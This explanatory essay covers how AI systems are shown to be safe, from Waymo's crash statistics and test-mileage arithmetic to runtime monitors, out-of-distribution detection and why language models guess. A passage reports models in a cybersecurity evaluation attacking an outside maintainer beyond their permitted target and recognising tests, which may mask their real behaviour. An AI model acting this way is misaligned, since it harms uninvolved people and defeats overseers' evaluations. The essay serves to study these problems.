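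Now suppose the perception network overestimates every distance by a quarter. When it reports 50 metres, the pedestrian is really 40 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 30 metres for braking. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = √100 = 10 metres per second

or 36 km/h. The controller did exactly what the engineers had proved it would do, so they would find no bug in it after the crash.

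They could allow for such errors. If they assume that the network never overestimates a distance by more than a quarter, the controller can brake at a reported distance of 62.5 metres, when the pedestrian is at least 50 metres away. The car will then brake earlier than it needs to whenever the network is accurate. The proof also rests on a new assumption about the network, the part that nobody could verify. No margin helps if the network misses the pedestrian, though monitors that detect unfamiliar input may catch some of these failures.

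Lean's kernel receives the complete statement and proof, which is everything it needs to check the proof. The controller's task is harder because it relies on a number that is supposed to describe the street, and it can't check that number against the street itself.

### Answers that no rule can recognise

A checker needs a rule that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If someone asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a mortgage, a short program can check the arithmetic. If they ask whether to take out the mortgage, the right answer depends on how secure their job is, how long they want to stay in the town and how much they would mind being short of money. A program could check that the payment is less than a third of their income, but many bad decisions would pass that test and some good ones would fail.

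When a chatbot summarises a report, software can confirm that every quotation appears in the original and that the summary is under 300 words. But it has no fixed rule for checking whether the summary leaves out the one finding that would change the reader's mind. Developers can have a second language model judge this, and it may do it well, but nobody has proved its verdict right either.

When Lean rejects a proof, only computing time is lost, and the model can try again a thousand times. Driving decisions have a deadline. If a car's checker rejects every path the planner proposes, the car still has to do something in the next second, and stopping may be dangerous too. Some driving decisions also depend on interpretation. When a bus driver waves at a junction, a checker can confirm that the robotaxi has room to pull out, but it has no rule for deciding whether the driver was waving to the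 robotaxi or to a friend on the pavement.

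## How much test results and miles driven can show

Even when no checker can decide whether a robotaxi was right to pull out at a junction, people can count how often its decisions end badly. This requires only an agreed list of bad outcomes, not a specification of good driving. But ruling out a rare failure takes an enormous number of trials, and the trials have to resemble the situations the system will encounter later.

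### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen n trials and no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

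p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without failing, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system's rate is below 3/n. If twenty companies each tested a system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n, on average about one of them would see no failures, and it could publish that result.

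Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American traffic produced about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

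Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer cars about 43.6, a difference of 10.9. That is only 1.65 times the amount by which the safer cars' count would typically vary by chance, which is about 6.6, the square root of 43.6. Even after 5 billion miles, cars that really were 20% safer would have only about an even chance of being shown to be safer.

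Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving was not a practical way to establish safety. Since then, Waymo has collected its miles mostly by carrying passengers, so the strongest evidence about its cars came after they were on public roads.

For a language model, a trial is one prompt and its answer. To show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in a million answers, its developers need about 3 million tests without a failure. Human judges who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Another model can judge the answers faster, but it will miss some failures. If it catches only a share s of them, a clean result shows only that

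p < 3 / (s × n)

so a judge that misses half the failures doubles the number of tests required.

The tests also have to be independent. Three million prompts made by rewording 30,000 questions a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than 30,000 tests, which would support a failure-rate limit of only one in 10,000. Sending the same prompt repeatedly mostly measures how much the answers vary by chance. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would fail a thousand times a day.

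### Three crashes instead of 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But that calculation was about deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

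Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives a better estimate of how often they happen. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

With slightly different luck, the 3 could have been 1 or 6. A common way to express this uncertainty is to add and subtract 1.96 times the square root of the count:

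3 ± 1.96 × √3 = −0.4 to 6.4

The lower limit is impossible, because a fleet can't have fewer than zero crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises RAND, Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for relying on this kind of approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k crashes when the long-run average for that distance is μ:

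P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

If the average, μ, were 8.77, the chance of 3 crashes or fewer would be only 2.5%. If it were 0.62, the chance of 3 or more would also be only 2.5%. The 95% range for the average is therefore 0.62 to 8.77, or 85% to 99% below 58. The table shows the same calculation for Waymo's other main outcomes, treating the human figure as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
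|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain any of these differences, but it matters more for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it had driven 67.1 million miles, so by the rule of three its rate there is below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that many miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash.

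### Where the human figure comes from

The 58 expected crashes come from a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. Waymo explains that its researchers start with police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, then give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

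The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a comparison and has since stopped operating. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars drive in it.

Police never learn about many crashes involving human drivers, while Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. For crashes with any injury, Waymo corrects for this using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. That leaves 68 of every 100 such crashes in police records, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because nobody has a good estimate for airbag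 crashes. If some serious crashes involving human drivers also go unreported, the uncorrected figures make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. The count is so low that if three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the total would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

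The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but researchers can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders can repeat the work because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its data, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

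### Two other analyses

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used much the same method on the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The paper passed peer review, though the researchers work for Waymo. It found significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks for all the main outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers, but some were too rare for the study to rule out a modest increase.

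The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a more independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads that several companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and judged that an ordinary driver would have told the police about only 22% of them. Most of the others were too minor, such as a car scraping its underside. Of the crashes a driver would have reported, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Per mile, these cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

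IIHS found large differences between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. Cruise had 50 crashes that met the same criteria, and Zoox had 10. Neither company published its mileage, so nobody can tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

All three analyses use the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo provides, and Waymo's current total includes most of the miles in the two older studies, so the results are not independent of each other. But the insurance institute applied its own definition of a crash and still found a large improvement. Waymo's cars have very likely injured fewer people on these streets than average drivers would have.

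### What an average hides

A car can have an excellent average and still behave badly in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 takes place near a stopped school bus, and a robotaxi is a hundred times as dangerous there as elsewhere. If its risk on an ordinary mile is 1 unit, its average risk is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 1.01

The average rises by only 1%, far less than the uncertainty in any of Waymo's figures, but the hundredfold difference would matter to a parent at the bus stop.

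On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the software fix that was meant to keep Waymo's cars stopped for school buses. Waymo had finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, yet most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after that date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

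When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The new inquiry is not a finding against the company. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, and notes that the regulator hasn't disclosed the total number of incidents.

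Without that total and the number of buses the cars encountered, outsiders can't calculate how well the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't eliminate the problem.

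At least one of these incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers don't set a high standard here.

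Nobody crashed that morning, so the incident doesn't appear in any of the crash statistics above. The incident also shows that the system being evaluated includes the people who advise the cars, and a software update can't correct all their mistakes.

Flooded roads are another rare hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely cross on faster roads. Waymo drove 89% of its miles through June 2026 in three generally dry areas, Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a low average crash rate gave little assurance about floods.

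### New software with an old record

The rule of three assumes that the failure probability stays the same from one trial to the next, but a software update can change it. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, as NHTSA noted when it opened its first school-bus investigation that October. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the school-bus fault appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known violation followed on September 22. The first 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault because the cars did not have it yet.

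Evidence about a single release builds up slowly. In October 2025 the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the faulty release drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks before its replacement began to arrive. If it had caused no serious injuries at all, the rule of three would have put its rate below

3 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.21 per million miles

which happens to equal the human benchmark. Seven flawless weeks would have been just enough to show that this version was no worse than an average driver at avoiding serious injuries, and by then Waymo was already replacing it.

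Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that separating them by release would make the statistics too weak, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. The combined total is a reasonable measure of what the service has done so far, but using it to predict how next month's software will perform assumes that the new version behaves like the old ones in situations that affect safety. Waymo therefore evaluates each release before using it on the road.

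Targeted tests can supply evidence faster. To show that a release wrongly passes fewer than one school bus in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake, many of which they can stage or simulate. Developers of language models can test more easily because they can run the same few million prompts on each new version, but it is hard for them to know whether those are the right prompts.

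### Why test questions are not a random sample

Developers can't draw test questions at random from everything people will ask a chatbot, as a pollster draws voters from a register, because no such list exists. They often choose questions because the answers are easy to mark or because someone suspects a particular weakness. An accurate test score can therefore be misleading about how well the chatbot will perform in use.

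Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2% of medical questions and 0.1% of all others. If 1% of test questions are medical, its measured failure rate will be

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%

If 10% of real questions are medical, the rate in use will be

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.29%

or well over twice as high. More questions in the same proportions would only measure the wrong number more precisely. The developers could correct it by giving medical questions more weight, as Waymo does for busy districts. But they can do this only for categories that they have thought of and tested. They could also sample real conversations, which is better, although people will use a more capable model for new tasks, such as running a company's computers, that hardly appear in the old records.

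Attackers make the problem worse because, as Omohundro warned, they search for the rare inputs that random tests miss. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can reuse and share it, so the average failure rate no longer predicts how often the safeguards will fail.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also tell that they are probably being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied whether models would sabotage safety research and found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use.

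The institute ran into this problem again after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. To find out how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked outsiders instead.

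Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 0% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend, because the later Anthropic models considered the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

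A small change to the rule of three shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of all tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide any evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so n clean results show that its failure rate in such situations is below

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, 3 million clean results provide only as much evidence as 300,000 from tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough.

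Even without this problem, a score of zero on 100 independent scenarios would only rule out failure rates above about 3%. A zero is also less reassuring if the model held back because attacking was difficult. GPT-5.5 also never delivered malicious code, but when it held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. It might well attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5, by contrast, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

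Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed that real people were at risk. But the maintainer Mythos 5 attacked in July was a real person, even though the model described them as simulated. The institute recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

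Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what models did with what they said when questioned. They recreated the July incident in a simulation and edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered correctly when asked that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. A test that only asked whether the attack was acceptable would have missed this behavior. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

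## Detecting unfamiliar situations and failing safely

Since tests can't find every rare failure in advance, engineers also try to catch failures while a system is running. A monitor checks whether the system can handle the current situation. If it can't, a switch hands control to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping the car or declining to answer. This can make an unreliable system much safer, but only if the monitor detects the problem and the fallback is safe at that moment.

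### Guards that place little trust in the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate that it would take about 115,000 years of testing to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Makers of critical systems such as aircraft therefore combine tests with a thorough understanding of how each critical part works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler programs, called guards, that check its behaviour as it runs.

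One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An AI system flies it, a conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. Neither the tracking nor the takeover uses machine learning, so engineers can verify both in the traditional way without knowing how the AI flies.

A robotaxi is harder to guard because the dangers around it move and have to be detected first. A guard that checks planned paths against a neural network's list of nearby objects can't correct errors in that list, and the verified controllers described earlier have the same weakness.

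Engineers could instead build a guard without machine learning, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something solid is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could verify this guard, but it would be crude. If the main software correctly identified a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the guard would detect only an obstacle and slam on the brakes. It would also miss many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways ones at junctions.

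They suggest using layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a simple shutdown system stops the plant if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. In a car, a second AI system could act as the limitation system by changing lanes early to avoid the box, so that the emergency brake is rarely needed.

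### How much a monitor helps

Suppose a robotaxi's main software makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and every error does harm unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 99% of errors, but also raises a false alarm on one in 100 of the other trips. The fallback is to pull over, which does harm once in every 10,000 uses. The expected harm per trip is

e(1 − c) + h(ec + f(1 − e))

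where e is the error rate, c the share of errors that the monitor catches, f the false alarm rate and h the chance that the fallback does harm. The first term covers missed errors and the second covers the fallback.

In 100,000 trips, the software makes 100 errors, and the monitor misses one of them. The car pulls over 99 times for real errors and 999 times for false alarms. These stops cause about 0.11 harms. Including the missed error, the total is about 1.1 harms, compared with 100 without a monitor. The table shows how this changes with a different monitor.

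| Monitor | Missed errors | Uses of the fallback | Harms per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As described | 1 | 1,098 | 1.1 |
| Catches 99.9%, with false alarms on 1 trip in 10 | 0.1 | 10,090 | 1.1 |
| As described, but blind to a tenth of the errors | 10.9 | 1,088 | 11.0 |

The more sensitive monitor misses one-tenth as many errors, but the car is no safer because it pulls over about nine times as often. It would also strand passengers on one trip in ten. Even with the original monitor, ten out of eleven stops are unnecessary, so the operator would be tempted to make it less sensitive.

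### When the monitor shares a blind spot

In the last row of the table, the monitor always misses a tenth of the main software's errors, perhaps because both use the same faulty list of objects, but it catches 99% of the rest. The harm rises tenfold. Improving the monitor elsewhere would hardly help, because there would still be 10.1 harms even if it caught all the remaining errors.

Engineers could easily overlook this problem. If they test the monitor on errors they already know how to produce, they may find that it catches 99% of them and never test it on other kinds of errors.

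Bloomfield and Rushby describe a fatal crash that shows how bad perception can affect everything that depends on it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified the victim as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, unknown and finally a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where the pedestrian was heading. A guard that checked the car's path against the same data would have had the same problem.

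A guard with its own sensors and software would be better. It could also do a simpler job, keeping a safety margin around every solid object, whether it is a cyclist or a bin. But as with Mobileye's two sensing systems, the benefit depends on the guard and the main system failing independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that testing can't establish independence well enough for strong assurance. The car also has to decide which system to follow when they disagree, and always following the more cautious one produces false alarms.

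Bloomfield and Rushby also favour software that continually predicts what the sensors will report next. A large gap between the prediction and the report, which they call a surprise, prompts a slower, more careful analysis. For example, if a car that the software has tracked for some time suddenly disappears, the software could consider whether something undetected, such as a white truck against a bright sky, is hiding it, and change lanes as a precaution. This method doesn't require a list of possible surprises, but they have only modest confidence in it and would still keep a conventional emergency backup.

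### What a detector can learn about the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. A detector has to learn this from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

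"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be anything. The main obstacle is overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar situations produce the same input. Suppose a detector was trained on images of pedestrians but not OneWheel riders, and a parked van hides a rider's legs so that the camera image is identical to one of a pedestrian. If the detector flags such images, it raises false alarms for pedestrians, and if it doesn't, it misses the riders. The better choice depends on how common riders are, which can't be learned from the training data.

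Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, under mild conditions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that removing the limit on complexity doesn't help, nor does letting the detector collect as many examples as it needs before stopping. Any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar.

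Both papers also contain positive results. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then follow a simple rule:

accept x ⟺ x is within τ of some training example

This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close to a familiar one. It does reject familiar inputs that are far from every training example, but these false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps. Filling the gaps can take a great deal of data. If ten well-spaced examples cover the range of one measurement, two measurements need about a hundred examples and six need about a million. A camera image consists of thousands or millions of measurements.

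The rule also needs a useful measure of distance. Two photographs of the same pedestrian, one in sun and one in shade, may differ in almost every pixel, so engineers tend to compare the features that a trained network extracts from the images. But Dietterich reports an experiment in which two such methods did no better than random guessing at telling 20 new kinds of image from 80 known ones.

A simpler method worked better. A network computes a score for each category it knows, and the detector flags an image if even the highest score is low. Researchers grade detectors by how often they rate a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%. In the results Dietterich reviewed, the simpler method got between 73% and 91%.

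According to Dietterich, these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network treats an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant because it detects the head and legs it was trained on and ignores the wings. An ordinary elephant behind a tree may look new because the tree hides some of its familiar features. A robotaxi might similarly treat a pedestrian carrying a long ladder as an ordinary pedestrian. Dietterich expects models trained on much more varied data to do better, since they are more likely to have features that can represent a OneWheel.

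Fang and colleagues still expect detection to work when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. They recommend designing different methods for different settings instead of looking for one that always works.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also have a model give several possible answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, produces a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. That probability is the method's coverage. For a network that labels objects on the road, it works like this:

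1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each image as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
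4. For a new image, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration images and 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives a new image 55% for "cyclist", 35% for "pedestrian" and 10% for "bin", the set contains "cyclist" and "pedestrian". The car can then choose an action that is safe for both.

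The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties), so there is a 90% probability that it ranks 90 or lower and falls within the threshold. This holds for any network, even a bad one, although a bad network will produce large and unhelpful sets.

The 90% coverage is an average. If four-fifths of the images are taken during the day and coverage on those is 98%, coverage at night could be as low as 58%, since 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. High coverage also requires a lot of data. With 99 images, the method can't guarantee more than 99% coverage without including every label, and a miss rate of one in 100 million would require about 100 million images.

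The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If the calibration images come from sunny streets and the car drives into snow, the new scores may be much higher than the old ones. If 40% of them exceed the threshold, coverage falls to 60%, and the method gives no warning. An object outside the list of labels is worse, because no set can contain the right answer. An empty set would at least be a warning, but the network in the example has only three labels. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one is above 30% and the set is never empty.

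### Why language models guess

A language model has a simple fallback, which is to reply that it doesn't know. Researchers measure how well this works with two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Coverage here means the share of questions a model answers, which is different from its meaning in conformal prediction. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those 80 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 10%. It could lower the risk by answering only the 50 questions on which it is most confident, but only if its more confident answers are more often right. If confidence and correctness are unrelated, the risk will stay near 10% however many questions it declines.

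Models often answer when they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. People's birthdays follow no general pattern that would let a model work them out, so it has to learn each one separately. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no mistakes.

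Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing always scores better, even if p is only 1 in 365. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong, and only the tenth can give any credit for declining.

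They propose choosing a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure loses a whole point. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the value of t, so that one model can be bold in a quiz and careful about medicine.

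Their argument shows that developers who want high test scores have a reason to train models that guess. It doesn't show that this is the main reason models guess. To show that, researchers would have to train similar models under different grading rules and compare them.

### Guessing rates and needless refusals

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the current version, a model's net score rises with each right answer, falls with each wrong one and doesn't change when the model declines to answer (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). This amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When the test was introduced, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

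The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These results came more than a year after Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI helped to explain the problem. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of only 4%, so developers can evidently reduce guessing a great deal in a leading model.

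The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it can be high even when most of the model's answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly (79 − 12 = 67). Since it doesn't get 21% of the questions right, its guessing rate is about 12/21, or 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet its coverage is about 91% (counting partial answers as declined), and its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is about 13%.

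A model can also have a low guessing rate because it declines questions it could have answered correctly. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. If Fable 5.2 declined 21 of every 79 questions it now gets right, it would give the same number of wrong answers, but its guessing rate would fall from about 57% to 12/42, or 29%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, but it would be a poor choice for factual knowledge.

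Caution is worth the lost answers if wrong answers do enough harm. The next table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that gets fewer questions right but has a guessing rate of 4%.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 44 |
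| Score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 32 |

Most people would prefer the model that answers more questions correctly for trivia, but the cautious model is much better for the dose of a medicine if users who get no answer can ask a pharmacist. If they can't, declining may do harm too. The comparison also puts Fable 5.2 at a slight disadvantage, because it might decline more often if the question stated a penalty of 9.

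### When stopping is dangerous

A car can't decline to drive once it is moving. If it can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it usually falls back to what the engineering body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In some partly automated cars, a person has to take over when the system alerts them. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so it has to reach this state by itself. It might stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive slowly to a car park, and the safest option depends on its surroundings.

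On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over with her underneath. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it dragged her for several yards and that Cruise later lost its licence to operate in the city, though they think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to that decision.

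Pulling over is often sensible after a side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit again. Here the car should have stayed where it was. The fallback failed because the choice between stopping and pulling over depended on the same kind of perception as ordinary driving. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

Waymo had a different problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting in the road added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

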